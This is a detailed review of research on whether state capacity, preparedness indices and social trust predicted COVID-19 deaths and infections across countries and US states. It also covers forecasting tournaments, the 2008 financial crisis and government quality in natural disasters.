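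Other studies of excess deaths disagree about the size of the link. According to the Niskanen Center, the 2022 study by Bollyky and colleagues found only small effects of state capacity. In its own analysis, the think tank paid more attention to undercounting and found that state capacity played a larger role. In a 2026 study using death registrations up to 2024, Jang and colleagues tested the GHS Index, not government effectiveness alone.

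### The American states

Comparing parts of one country removes many differences in record-keeping. *State Capacity and COVID-19 Responses* (Auerbach, Lerner and Ridge, 2024) compared excess deaths in the 50 American states from April to December 2020, using figures from a single federal agency. States had wide control over the early response. The four states in the next table adopted all five restrictions counted in the study: limits on gatherings, closures of schools and of non-essential businesses, restrictions on restaurants, and stay-at-home orders.

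| State | Capacity rank out of 50 | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 5 | 2.5% |
| West Virginia | 24 | 4.6% |
| New York | 26 | 13.1% |
| Mississippi | 50 | 13.8% |

Auerbach and colleagues compare two conservative states, West Virginia and Mississippi, and two liberal ones, New York and Massachusetts. In each pair, the more capable state had far fewer excess deaths. But West Virginia and New York have almost the same capacity rank and very different death rates, so capacity leaves much unexplained even among these four states.

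Across all 50 US states, those with higher capacity had lower excess mortality after adjusting for age, race and the governor's party. By 1 April 2021, they had also distributed more vaccine doses per person and fully vaccinated a larger share of their people. Comparing states is a useful test of vaccine delivery because international comparisons mix administrative skill with the money to buy doses.

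The number of restrictions a state adopted did not by itself predict its excess deaths. When Auerbach and colleagues let the effect of restrictions vary with state capacity, more restrictions were associated with fewer deaths in high-capacity states, but there was almost no relationship in the others. Among states with all five restrictions, the model predicted excess mortality about 8 percentage points lower in the high-capacity group than in the rest. Stay-at-home orders seemed to account for most of the difference. That fits the theory, because people can ignore a stay-at-home order more easily than they can get around a school closure.

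If this is right, capacity works by making policies effective. Suppose a stay-at-home order would prevent 1,000 deaths if everyone obeyed it, and proportionally fewer if only some did. A state that gets 80 per cent of people to comply would prevent 800 deaths, and one that gets 20 per cent would prevent 200. If neither issues the order, the first state's greater ability to enforce it saves nobody. Capacity would then predict fewer deaths only where governments chose useful policies, and a simple comparison of capable and weak states would miss much of capacity's value.

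The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. The effect of restrictions differed between more and less capable states with a p-value of 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The restrictions also varied little, since 48 of the 50 states adopted at least three of the five, so a few states could strongly influence the result.

The measure of capacity is a bigger concern. Auerbach and colleagues inferred capacity from 14 indicators, and innumeracy, murder, illiteracy and poverty affected the score most. Corruption convictions and a measure of state finances, which are more closely related to administration, hardly affected it. The score also includes infant mortality, which Hanson and Sigman left out of their measure.

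A state with a low score is therefore likely to have poorer and less educated residents, who may die of COVID-19 more often however well officials work. They may also be less able to work from home, which would weaken a stay-at-home order even if it were well enforced. Auerbach and colleagues report that their main result holds after adjusting for state output and a federal index of social vulnerability. They also found fewer excess deaths and more vaccinations in states where the government employs a larger share of the population. These checks make it less likely that deprivation fully explains the link between capacity and deaths, but they do not show that enforcement explains why restrictions worked better in some states.

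### Income, reputation and cause

Income is the most obvious rival explanation in the international studies. It does not fully explain the differences in deaths, since Peru and Mongolia had similar incomes but very different excess mortality. Gisselquist and Vaccaro still found a link with capacity after adjusting for income, which Serikbayeva and colleagues did not do. But income and capacity are so closely related that this result depends heavily on the minority of countries where they diverge, such as rich countries with weak administrations. A few unusual cases among these countries, or poor death records in some of them, could change the result considerably.

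Reverse causation, in which a high death toll lowers a government's score, is a smaller concern. Serikbayeva and colleagues used scores from 2018, and Gisselquist and Vaccaro used measures from 2015 and 2019, so the pandemic cannot have affected them. Da Silva and colleagues used scores from 2020, which the pandemic could have affected, but governance scores change slowly, so reverse causation probably explains little of their result.

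The studies also cannot rule out that an older feature of a society, such as its level of education, produced both a capable government and fewer deaths. Auerbach and colleagues say that their observational data cannot prove causation. None of these studies follows governments that became more capable.

### Capacity that governments do not use

Some governments had the means to respond but did not use them fully or in time. The United States cancelled public events 45 days after its fifth confirmed case, according to Gisselquist and Vaccaro. Stowell and colleagues compare the United States with Canada. Twenty weeks after each country had reported ten deaths, the United States had 43 reported deaths per 100,000 people and Canada had 24, although Canada has a larger share of very old people. The United States scored about half a standard deviation below Canada on their measure of a government's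 reach into its population and almost a full standard deviation below it on policy responsiveness, which suggests that its choices contributed more to the gap in deaths than its abilities did.

The measure of responsiveness is flawed, though. Stowell and colleagues divide the strictness of a country's rules by its recent infection rate, so a country with few infections automatically looks more responsive. Fewer infections also mean fewer deaths, so part of the link between responsiveness and deaths is built into the measure. Stowell and colleagues also conclude that policies work only where governments have enough capacity, but their main equation, fitted to 116 countries, adds the effects of policy and capacity without testing whether one depends on the other.

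*State capacity impact on COVID-19 mortality in Brazil* compares health regions within one country. Regions whose health managers had more schooling had fewer COVID-19 deaths, as did those with better primary care. According to the study, a region may have capacity on paper without using it, and the data cannot show which regions used theirs.

Unused capacity is a plausible explanation for the American death toll. But if every capable country with many deaths is said to have left its capacity unused, no death toll could disprove the claim that capacity saves lives. To test the explanation, researchers would need to record what governments did without reference to infections or deaths. The count of restrictions in the American states does this, but it only covers which rules each state adopted, not whether anyone enforced them.

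## Did trust predict how countries fared?

No government has enough police to keep a whole population indoors, so a stay-at-home order depends largely on people's willingness to follow it. People who trust their government may believe its advice, and people who trust their neighbours may accept a sacrifice because they expect others to do the same. In the best-known test of this idea, Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and found that trust, unlike preparedness indices, was strongly linked to infections.

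### The study of 177 countries

The study covered January 2020 to September 2021 and looked separately at infections per person and the infection-fatality ratio, which is the share of infected people who died. This distinguishes success in preventing the disease from success in treating it. Estimated infections ranged from 1 per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan.

Bollyky and colleagues first adjusted each country's figures for factors that governments cannot quickly change. For infections, these were season, altitude, income, population density and likely earlier exposure to related coronaviruses, estimated from the number of local bat species that may carry them. For the infection-fatality ratio, they adjusted mainly for age, which accounted for 46.7 per cent of the differences between countries, but also for income, body weight, smoking, air pollution and chronic illness.

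They then compared the adjusted figures with 28 indicators, using a separate regression for each. To allow for so many tests, they accepted only p-values below 0.0018, which is the usual threshold of 0.05 divided by 28. The table shows some of the results for infections. Each coefficient is the change in the logarithm of infections when an indicator rises by one standard deviation.

| Indicator | Countries with data | Coefficient | 95% interval | Passed the strict test |
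|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal trust | 75 | −0.67 | −0.94 to −0.42 | Yes |
| Trust in government | At least 131 | −0.25 | −0.36 to −0.11 | Yes |
| Government corruption | At least 167 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.27 | Yes |
| Government effectiveness | 176 | −0.16 | −0.34 to −0.01 | No |
| Income inequality | 150 | 0.17 | 0.00 to 0.31 | No |
| GHS Index | 170 | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.07 | No |
| JEE | 88 | −0.15 | −0.35 to 0.07 | No |

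A coefficient of −0.67 means about 49 per cent fewer infections, and −0.25 means about 22 per cent fewer. Interpersonal trust accounted for 16.5 per cent of the variation in infections and trust in government for 7.4 per cent. Another 60.6 per cent remained unexplained, and the true share may be larger because the calculation treats the two kinds of trust as independent and counts some variation twice if they overlap.

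Trust had no link with the infection-fatality ratio. This fits the idea that trust works through behaviour, since it can keep people from catching the virus but does little for patients already in hospital. However, measures of health care had no favourable link with the ratio either, even though better care would be expected to lower it. The test may therefore be too crude to detect real links. In countries without antibody surveys, IHME predicted the ratio from other national characteristics, so the comparison partly tests IHME's model.

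The result for government effectiveness is also weaker evidence against state capacity than it looks. The indicator failed the strict test, but its interval excludes zero, and its coefficient is about the same size as the one for corruption, which passed. Bollyky and colleagues also removed the influence of income from infections but not from the indicators, which shrinks the coefficient of any indicator that rises with income. If income accounts for 62 per cent of the variation in state capacity, as Hanson and Sigman's figures imply, only 38 per cent of the true coefficient would remain, so a true value of −0.40 would appear as about −0.15. Trust in government tracks income less closely, so its coefficient should shrink less.

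### The Denmark calculation

To show how much trust might matter, Bollyky and colleagues calculated how many infections there would have been if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which they placed at the 75th percentile. Infections in countries already above that level were left unchanged. A country one standard deviation below it in interpersonal trust, for example, would have had about half as many infections. Worldwide, infections would have been 40.3 per cent lower with more interpersonal trust, or 12.9 per cent lower with more trust in government. The two figures come from alternative scenarios, so they cannot be added together.

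The comparison with Denmark seems to fit only trust in government. Erin Hulland Frame, joint first author of the study by Bollyky and colleagues, makes it only for that measure when discussing the calculation in a 2023 dissertation. For interpersonal trust, the 75th percentile was a country where about 33 per cent of people said that most people can be trusted, while the highest figure in any country was 77 per cent. "Worldwide" also overstates the coverage, since the 40.3 per cent comes from the 75 countries with data on interpersonal trust.

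More importantly, the calculation holds only if trust itself reduced infections. If inequality makes people distrustful and also forces poor people to go to work when they are ill, for example, a campaign that raised trust but left inequality alone would prevent few infections. Bollyky and colleagues state this condition and say that they did not design the study to identify causes. Ntoumi and Zumla (2022), in *Advancing accurate metrics for future pandemic preparedness*, also note that the study did not cover all confounders and could not show causation, but they drop the condition when they write that with trust in governments the world "would have experienced 13% fewer infections".

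### How firm is the link?

Inequality may confound the results for trust, because low interpersonal trust was closely correlated with both inequality and corruption in the study's data. Bollyky and colleagues tested one indicator at a time because the indicators overlap so much and many countries lack data, but regressions of this kind cannot separate the effects of the three.

In *Trust, state capacity, and the epidemiological mystery of Covid*, a reanalysis for the Niskanen Center, Dolan (2022) regressed adjusted infections in 152 countries on interpersonal trust, trust in government, corruption, inequality and income. Together these factors explained 32 per cent of the variation in infections. With the other factors held constant, countries with more interpersonal trust and less corruption had fewer infections, but trust in government made no detectable difference. Inequality and corruption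 therefore do not fully explain the link between interpersonal trust and infections, though something Dolan did not measure could.

Bollyky and colleagues measured trust in government with two surveys. Where a country had only one, they estimated the other statistically, repeating the estimate 100 times to reflect the uncertainty. They did not estimate missing data on interpersonal trust, so their strongest result, which is for interpersonal trust, comes from fewer than half of the 177 countries. It is not directly comparable with the result for the GHS Index, which covers 170.

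The surveys also ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after the pandemic began. *National health governance, science and the media* reports that trust in government rose in 2020 in countries that almost eliminated the virus, such as Australia and New Zealand, and fell sharply in Germany and the United Kingdom. A government's success can therefore raise trust in it. This is less of a problem for interpersonal trust, which usually changes slowly.

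In some countries, people may report more trust in their government than they feel because they are wary of criticising it. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* reports that 78.1 per cent of Ethiopians trust their government, against 23.1 per cent of Nigerians, although similar shares (11.9 and 12.6 per cent) trust most people. Answers can be ambiguous even in free countries. Badman, Wang and colleagues point out that trust surveys are usually too coarse to distinguish trust in institutions from trust in the politicians who run them.

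IHME estimated infections from deaths, hospital patients and reported cases, and its range for Afghanistan runs from 507 to 1,111 infections per 1,000 people. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found more complete data where people trusted health workers, perhaps because they were more willing to get tested. If IHME overcorrected for undercounting, it would have exaggerated infections in distrustful countries and made the effect of trust look stronger than it was. If it undercorrected, it would have hidden part of a real effect.

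Bollyky and colleagues tried to answer this objection by repeating the analysis with only the places that had antibody surveys, including 101 countries, and again without IHME's correction for uncounted deaths. They report that the links with trust persisted in nearly all their checks. The links also held in the period up to 15 October 2020, before mass vaccination began, so vaccines cannot explain them. The coefficients for that period were −0.62 for interpersonal trust and −0.31 for trust in government. None of these checks addresses confounding.

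It is less clear how trust reduced infections before vaccines arrived. Later, upper-middle-income and high-income countries with more trust vaccinated a larger share of their people. But when the researchers used smartphone data to find each country's largest fall in movement, only low corruption was associated with a larger fall. The largest fall over a day or week is a poor measure of months of caution, though, and studies of behaviour provide more evidence for the role of trust. *A practical agenda for incorporating trust into pandemic preparedness and response* (Bollyky and Petersen, 2024) cites research in 19 European countries that linked both kinds of trust to compliance with stay-at-home measures. Research in 18 African countries linked them to more hand-washing and mask-wearing.

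### Comparisons within countries

Survey answers are easier to compare within one country, where the political system and the wording of the questions are mostly the same. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* used General Social Survey data from 2002 to 2018, so every answer predates the pandemic. Higher average trust in other people went with lower COVID-19 mortality. The study suggests that inequality and people's failure to follow public health measures may be part of the reason.

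Within the United States and Brazil, Hulland Frame found that neither kind of trust predicted a state's infections or infection-fatality ratio up to May 2022. But the surveys were designed to represent whole countries, so the figures for some small states came from a handful of people, and estimated trust varied much less between states than between countries. Another comparison of American states, which the dissertation cites, did find fewer infections and deaths where interpersonal trust was higher. Those states also had less poverty and more education, so, as in the international comparisons, trust may not explain the difference.

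Sweden's experience suggests that the value of trust depends on what a government asks people to do, since citizens who trust their government may follow lenient advice as readily as strict advice. *National health governance, science and the media* suggests that Swedes' trust in their government may have encouraged a relaxed attitude, and notes that Swedes changed their movements less than people in other European cities early in the first wave. Trust in a particular response can also differ between similar countries. *Political trust in the handling of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that in 2021, 61 per cent of Danes but only 42 per cent of Swedes trusted their government's handling of the pandemic.

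### Trust and state capacity

The economists Besley and Dann argue that trust is an aspect of state capacity, not a rival to it, even if trust predicts infections and government effectiveness does not. In an article for the London School of Economics, they compare countries' excess mortality in 2020–21 with tax revenue as a share of GDP and with interpersonal trust. Excess mortality tends to be lower where either is higher, and the pattern for trust also appears among 22 rich democracies. These are simple correlations, and they acknowledge that generous welfare systems, such as those in the Nordic countries, could explain part of them.

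Besley and Dray argue in *Trust as state capacity* (2022) that people who consider a policy worthwhile are more willing to comply, which makes it cheaper to carry out and may make other policies possible. Suppose a lockdown works if 90 of every 100 households obey it. Officials would have to compel ten households if 80 obeyed willingly, but 50 if only 40 did, which may be more than they can manage. The published version, *Trust and state effectiveness* (2024), includes evidence on voluntary compliance in the United Kingdom during COVID-19. However, this argument concerns trust in government, and the stronger statistical link is with trust in other people.

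Fukuyama and López-Calva, in an article on interest.co.nz, instead treat state capacity, social trust and political leadership as separate factors. Eastern Europe may be a case where capacity and trust differed. The Niskanen Center found that governments there were somewhat more capable than is typical for their countries' incomes, yet excess mortality was higher than its model predicted. The center suggests that low trust outweighed the benefit of capacity, but this is speculative because it looked for an explanation only after finding the unexpected deaths.

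Trust and capacity may also produce each other. The Economics Observatory describes a view of state building in which citizens and government reinforce each other's efforts. Dolan proposes that trust works both directly, through compliance, and indirectly, by helping to create capable governments with better health systems. Dolan modelled reported deaths using the quality of health systems and several factors that raise the reported toll in capable states, such as an older population and fuller counting. Adding the two kinds of trust increased the explained variation from 40 to 51 per cent, and both were associated with fewer deaths. The model's overall fit looks better than it should because Dolan's measure of how fully countries counted their dead is based on reported deaths, so these appear on both sides of the equation.

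Dolan also found that infections rose with state capacity among weak states and fell with it among strong ones. A straight-line test can miss such a pattern, which is another reason to doubt that capacity made no difference. Dolan noticed the curve in a plot before testing for it, which weakens the evidence, but the curve also appeared with Hanson and Sigman's separate measure of capacity.

Whether trust counts as part of state capacity is mostly a question of definition, but where trust comes from matters in practice. If honest and competent administration builds trust, then studies that hold trust constant leave out part of what good administration achieves. If trust comes from older features of a society, such as economic equality, a better civil service may do little to change it.

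### Can governments raise trust?

Bollyky and colleagues wrote that governments can foster trust even during a crisis, and recommended spending on risk communication and work with communities. Their data could not support this claim, because they did not follow any country as its trust rose. Two years later, Bollyky and Petersen wrote more cautiously that trust often takes decades to build but can disappear quickly, and that governments should plan for the possibility that attempts to raise it will fail. Some scholars they cite think trust between citizens grows only with deep changes, such as less corruption, less inequality and fairer institutions.

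Trust in government can change within a year, as it did in Australia, New Zealand, Germany and the United Kingdom in 2020. But it was less strongly linked to infections than interpersonal trust was, and governments have no proven way of raising interpersonal trust quickly.

Protecting existing trust is more realistic, though it can have a short-term downside. In research that Bollyky and Petersen describe, telling people about a vaccine's side effects made them less willing to take it but more trusting of the person who told them. Vague reassurance reduced both willingness and trust. Bollyky and Petersen also recommend supporting people's incomes during restrictions, lifting the restrictions as soon as possible, and not condemning people who refuse to comply. Many unvaccinated people felt pressured and discriminated against, and came to trust the authorities even less.

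Recent work focuses more on building trust before an emergency. WHO has an initiative to define measures that do this, and *How to shore up trust during the “cold-period” between pandemics* (2026) examines the lack of attention to public trust in preparedness plans. *Understanding crisis dynamics during public health emergencies* (2026), a review, concludes that trust is the main influence on whether the social effects of an epidemic lead to cooperation or resistance. The review offers a framework but does not test whether a government that raises trust gets better results.

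Where trust is low, governments can work through people the public already trusts. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia, transmission began to fall after the government and aid groups recruited youth leaders, pastors and imams to check households for infected people, though other measures may also have contributed. Stricter rules seem to be a poor substitute. A study of 41 low-trust communities during COVID-19 found no link between how strict the rules were and how much people washed their hands or kept their distance. Bollyky and Petersen advise governments to identify low-trust communities before a crisis by measuring trust locally, and to involve their leaders in planning.

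## Could the results have been forecast from what was known beforehand?

The studies of preparedness, government and trust all looked for patterns after the deaths had occurred. A pattern that fits past deaths may still predict future ones badly. A model with enough adjustable parameters can match every death rate in its data exactly and still be useless for predicting the rate in a country outside the data.

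Leave-one-out testing is a common form of out-of-sample test. With 166 countries, a researcher sets one aside, say Ghana, fits the model to the other 165 and uses the result to predict Ghana's deaths. The researcher repeats this for every country and compares the errors with those from simply guessing the average every time:

score = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

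A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0. Suppose three countries have outcomes of 4, 6 and 8. Guessing the average, 6, gives squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, which total 8. A model that predicts 5, 6 and 7 has squared errors totaling 2, so it scores 0.75. One that predicts 7, 6 and 5 has squared errors totaling 18, so it scores −1.25. A score falls below zero when a pattern learned from the other countries predicts worse than guessing the average.

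### The Model Challenges

*The Model Challenges* (Golden, Slough and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that applied this test to COVID-19. Between December 2020 and January 2021, social scientists submitted models to predict each country's total reported deaths per million people by 31 August 2021. Each model could use up to three variables. The organisers supplied about two dozen variables measured before the pandemic, including government effectiveness, trust and corruption, and participants could add their own.

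The organisers received 26 models for the 166 countries and added two benchmarks. One used standard epidemiological variables, such as the share of people over 65 and hospital beds per person. The other came from the lasso, a simple algorithm that selects, from all the available variables, only those that help predict the outcome.

The best model scored 0.483, the lasso 0.377 and the median model 0.171. Only three of the 28 models beat the lasso, and eight scored below zero. Because the outcome was the logarithm of deaths per million, typical errors can be expressed as multiples. Guessing the average was typically wrong by a factor of about 6.5, the median model by about 5.5 and the best model by almost 4. If the best model predicted 280 deaths per million, an actual figure anywhere from about 70 to 1,100 would have been unsurprising.

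A model called "Pandemic Readiness" scored 0.04, against 0.171 for "Government Capacity" and 0.42 for "Government Capacity and Social Inequality". The names are misleading, so the gap adds less than it seems to the evidence that general capacity predicts outcomes better than specific preparation. The version of "Pandemic Readiness" that came with coefficients used access to sanitation, a measure of infection and trust in government. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about the GHS Index.

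The model that scored 0.42 combined government effectiveness with health care quality and income inequality, so its score doesn't measure government capacity alone either. Health care quality had the largest coefficient. "Perverse Development" included no measure of government and scored 0.392 using only access to sanitation and the human development index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy.

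Trust was the most popular idea among participants, but it was not enough to make a model predictive. The models "Institutional Trust" and "Trust and Social Safety" scored 0.005 and −0.159. The submissions still did better than chance on average, scoring 0.11, while models that the organisers assembled at random from the same variables averaged −0.06.

### Forecasts with fixed coefficients

Even the leave-one-out scores overstate what anyone could have forecast. Participants chose the variables in advance, but the organisers estimated the coefficients from August 2021 deaths in the other countries, which nobody knew in January. In a stricter contest, participants had to set the coefficients in advance too, and only three of the 14 international entries scored above zero. The table compares the two versions of some models.

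| Model | Coefficients estimated afterwards | Coefficients fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in Authoritarian Government | 0.483 | 0.141 |
| Government Capacity and Social Inequality | 0.42 | −0.356 |
| Perverse Development | 0.392 | −0.369 |
| Populism and Social Trust | 0.241 | 0.097 |
| Government Capacity and Development | −0.007 | −0.121 |

Much of the drop comes from underestimating how deadly the pandemic would be overall. The second and third models in the table used a value of 4 for an average country, close to the actual average in November 2020. By August 2021 the average had reached 5.64, which means about five times as many deaths per million in a typical country. That error lowered each model's score by roughly 0.77. Without it, both would have scored about 0.4, so they predicted the differences between countries about as well as the versions fitted afterwards.

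That is better news for rankings, which depend on relative positions, not the total number of deaths. But the participants had a large advantage over anyone making a ranking in 2019. They could see each country's deaths up to 16 November 2020, which were already part of the August 2021 total they had to predict. The tournament's website also showed how closely each variable matched those deaths. However, they had to submit before the Delta variant emerged and with little idea of how vaccination would go.

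### Who counted the dead

The tournament's main weakness is that it used reported deaths, which many countries undercounted. Missing nine of every ten deaths lowers a country's figure by about 2.3 on the logarithmic scale, more than the standard deviation of 1.87 across all countries. A model could therefore score well by predicting how fully governments counted deaths.

The best models suggest that reported deaths depended partly on how well countries recorded them. In the winning model, "Trust in Authoritarian Government", one standard deviation more access to sanitation was associated with about three times as many reported deaths. The participants had included sanitation only as a control, yet it accounted for much of the model's success. In "Government Capacity and Social Inequality", better health care was associated with about five times as many deaths. The lasso selected both sanitation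 and health care quality from all the available variables, and both were associated with more deaths. Countries with good sewers and hospitals usually also test patients and register deaths, which would raise their reported totals without more people dying.

Age may also explain the result, since countries with good sanitation tend to have older populations. But the epidemiological benchmark included the share of people over 65 and scored only 0.074, so age alone is probably not the explanation. The explanation submitted with "Perverse Development" was that more developed countries were more exposed to the virus because of their age structure, mobility and population density. The tournament cannot separate these influences.

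Undercounting may also have hidden a benefit of good government. "Government Capacity and Social Inequality", a paper by tournament participants, predicted that reported deaths would rise with effectiveness among weak states, which count more of their dead as they improve, and fall among strong ones, which prevent more deaths. The fitted curve had this shape, with a peak slightly below average effectiveness. Dolan found a similar curve for infections. Repeating the tournament with age-standardised excess deaths would be a fairer test.

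### Experts and combined models

In the first half of 2021, the organisers asked other social scientists to judge the submissions. One group saw six models at a time, with figures on how well each had explained deaths up to February 2021, and estimated the probability that each would turn out best. *Gathering, evaluating, and aggregating social scientific models* (Golden, Slough and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that none of the experts' top five models was in the actual top five. The experts' favourites across this and a second exercise included "Institutional Trust" and "Government Capacity and Development", which both scored about zero.

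The comparison was somewhat unfair to the experts. The organisers left the winning model out of the exercise. They also asked the experts which model would best explain the differences that remained after accounting for variables chosen by an algorithm, but ranked the models by how well they predicted deaths overall. A model that relied on sanitation could predict deaths well overall but explain little of the remaining differences. Most of the experts who started did not finish. In the second exercise, a different group decided how much weight to give each model in a combined prediction, and they too did worse than an algorithm.

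That algorithm, known as stacking, gives each model a weight and chooses the weights that make the combined prediction most accurate. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The combination used only three of the models and beat the best single one by 4 per cent. It remained ahead when Golden and colleagues tested it on deaths up to June 2022, but this was not an independent test, because the 2022 totals include everyone who had died by August 2021.

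Combining models also helped with short-term forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths. UMass Amherst reports that a combined forecast performed most consistently, although it was less accurate for dates further ahead. For rankings of countries, the gain from combining models was small compared with the gap between the best model and a perfect one, and a weighted average can't add information that all of the models lack.

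### The financial crash of 2008

The 2008 financial crisis allows a similar comparison for a different kind of shock. It spread across the world within months and involved complicated new securities whose risks regulators and investors had misjudged. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) tested whether more than 60 national features, all measured in 2006 or earlier, were related to the crisis's severity in 107 countries. They inferred severity from changes in GDP, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates, assuming that all four reflect one underlying quantity.

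The only feature consistently linked to a more severe crisis was rapid growth of the stock market relative to the economy between 2003 and 2006. Scores for control of corruption, regulatory quality and the rule of law, which overlap heavily with government effectiveness, had no significant link to severity once Rose and Spiegel adjusted for income and population. Two measures of preparation specific to banking, the strictness of rules on bank capital and the official powers of bank supervisors, were not reliable predictors either.

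The results do not rule out modest effects. Rose and Spiegel express severity on the scale of stock market losses, and for each extra point on the control of corruption score, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Richer countries also tended to suffer more, so a country's exposure may have concealed the quality of its response, as with COVID-19.

A year later Rose and Spiegel (2010), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, repeated the search with newer data, seven measures of severity and six samples of countries. They focused on features that other researchers had linked to the crisis. Of these, credit market regulation had the most robust link to severity. Countries with looser rules fared worse on six of the seven measures, even when the analysis adjusted for five other features.

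Rose and Spiegel then tried the same predictor on the global slowdowns of 1991–92 and 2001–02. Looser regulation was never significantly linked to worse growth in either, and in several samples it was significantly linked to better growth. This is a harder test than leaving out one country, because the pattern has to hold in a different crisis. Governments that had tightened their credit rules because of the 2008 results would have had no good reason to expect protection from a downturn like the earlier two.

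In *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, Frankel and Saravelos (2011) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They avoided choosing predictors with hindsight by reviewing 83 studies, mostly of earlier crises, to see which indicators had worked most often. The top indicator was a country's foreign currency reserves, which were significant in 50 of the studies. Reserves held in 2007 also predicted which countries the 2008–09 crisis hit. Frankel and Saravelos attribute the difference from Rose and Spiegel's results mainly to their own choice to measure damage from late 2008 to early 2009 instead of over whole calendar years.

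Their success is real but narrow, because some of their measures of damage, such as currency depreciation and needing a loan from the International Monetary Fund, are problems that reserves directly help to prevent. Economists had also learned from decades of currency crises that reserves matter. Political and legal indicators had been significant in only six of the 83 studies, though researchers had tested them less often.

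### Ranking countries before a crisis

A readiness index resembles the Model Challenges entries with fixed coefficients, because its makers must choose the weights before they know the outcome. Participants in the challenges could at least use the first months of COVID-19 as a guide. Anyone ranking countries' readiness for a large AI crisis has no comparable record, and the weights that would have worked for a pandemic or a banking crisis may be wrong for an AI crisis.

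Such a ranking would also need to separate exposure from the ability to respond. In both crises, richer countries tended to have worse raw figures, partly because of their connections to the rest of the world. The countries that use AI most widely may likewise have both capable governments and more systems that can fail. An index that counts only strengths could give its highest rankings to the countries that later suffer the most damage.

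Capacity could reduce the harm from a crisis and still be a poor predictor of how countries fare, because differences in exposure, luck and record-keeping could outweigh its effect in comparisons between countries. Similarly, seat belts save lives, but knowing who wears one is a weak guide to who will die on the roads, because people differ so much in how far and how dangerously they drive.

Errors as large as those in the Model Challenges make exact ranks almost meaningless, so it would be more honest to sort countries into broad groups. An index's developers could also state in advance which outcomes it should predict, and test it on smaller technological failures as they occur, since large crises of a new kind are too rare to test it on. Floods, by contrast, happen often enough for researchers to check a model against later ones.

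## Does government quality predict deaths in natural disasters?

Natural disasters are in some ways a cleaner test of government than COVID-19. There are thousands of them, so one unlucky country has less effect on the results. Instruments record how strong an earthquake or storm was, so researchers can compare countries that faced similar hazards. Governments also have no control over when a cyclone arrives. Cevik and Jalles (2023) note in *Corruption Kills* that a magnitude 7 earthquake killed more than 200,000 people in Haiti in 2010, while earthquakes of similar magnitude did little harm in Mexico and New Zealand.

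The test is also imperfect because governments influence some hazards. Dams and levees, for example, change how large a flood becomes. Most studies also rely on EM-DAT, a database that includes an event only if it killed at least ten people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or an appeal for international aid. It may therefore omit a storm that a well-prepared country gets through unharmed. *Institutions, Poverty, and Tropical Cyclone Mortality* (Tennant, 2019) compared the database with a list of 1,157 tropical storm strikes on inhabited areas. Storms were less likely to appear in EM-DAT if they hit richer countries or countries with more effective governments, so the database leaves out some of those governments' successes.

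Death tolls also mainly include people who die immediately. Later deaths that a storm causes indirectly are hard to trace to it, as Young and Hsiang (2024) note in *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States*.

### Institutions, corruption and taxes

Much of this research began with Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005). According to *Gimme Shelter* (Ahlbom and Povitkina, 2016), Kahn found fewer deaths in democracies and in countries with more effective government, stronger rule of law and less corruption. Later studies tried to account better for each hazard's strength and how many people it reached.

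Tennant mapped the winds and rainfall of each tropical cyclone onto population data. For storms between 1996 and 2016, government effectiveness one standard deviation higher was associated with about 70 per cent fewer deaths, or 50 per cent fewer after adjusting for income. This association held when Tennant also adjusted for infant mortality and school enrolment, but the one with income did not. Storms killed more people in areas where infant mortality was high relative to the rest of the country, which may be a sign of weak local services. Tennant and Gilmore published a version of this work in 2020. Blackwood (2020) reports in *Effective government saves lives in cyclones, other disasters* that it covered more than 1,000 cyclones and found fewer deaths under effective governments, even among countries of similar wealth.

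Ahlbom and Povitkina (published in a journal in 2017 as Persson and Povitkina) asked whether good administration without democracy is enough to protect people from disasters. Elections give leaders a reason to protect the public, and competent officials make that protection effective. The study covers 125 countries and counts the people who needed urgent help, such as food or shelter, after each disaster. It measures institutional quality on a scale from 0 to 10 that combines corruption, law and order, and the bureaucracy.

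Before any adjustment, each extra point of institutional quality was associated with about 40 per cent fewer people affected. (The paper reports 67.5 per cent because it drops a minus sign when converting the coefficient.) After adjustment for democracy, income, population and disaster frequency, institutional quality was not associated with the number of people affected on average, but its combination with democracy was. More democracy was associated with fewer people affected only in countries with institutions at least about as good as Poland's, and better institutions only in countries at least about as democratic as Hungary.

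In the least democratic countries, better institutions were associated with more people affected by disasters. This may be because a capable bureaucracy serves only favoured groups, or because it registers more of the people who need help. The data also lack Singapore and several other well-run authoritarian states, which would best show whether state capacity can work without democracy.

Cevik and Jalles studied corruption and disaster deaths in 135 countries from 1980 to 2020, though gaps in the data reduced the number in the main regressions to between 88 and 117. They write that the difference between the least and most corrupt countries implies a sixfold increase in deaths per person. But in their table, each point on a six-point corruption scale is associated with only about 2 per cent more deaths, or about 13 per cent across the whole scale.

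Cevik and Jalles also report that corruption matters in developing countries but not in advanced ones. However, the two estimates are too close, given their margins of error, to show that the groups differ. The regressions also do not adjust for hazard strength, so they treat a year with a catastrophic earthquake like any other.

*State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (Tol, 2021) measures state capacity by tax revenue. It combines death tolls with readings from seismographs, wind gauges and rain gauges, so the data include extreme events that harmed nobody. Countries that collected more tax were less likely to report any deaths after an extreme event. But when an event did kill people, these countries lost a larger share of their population.

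Tol suggests that larger states stop smaller hazards from doing harm, so only the worst hazards remain among their deadly events. Suppose two countries each have eight small floods and two large ones. In the weaker state, each small flood kills 10 people and each large one kills 200, for a total of 480 deaths and an average of 48 per deadly flood. In the stronger state, the small floods kill nobody and each large one kills 150, for a total of 300 deaths but an average of 150 per deadly flood. A study limited to deadly floods would therefore find about three times as many deaths per flood in the stronger state, even though fewer people died there.

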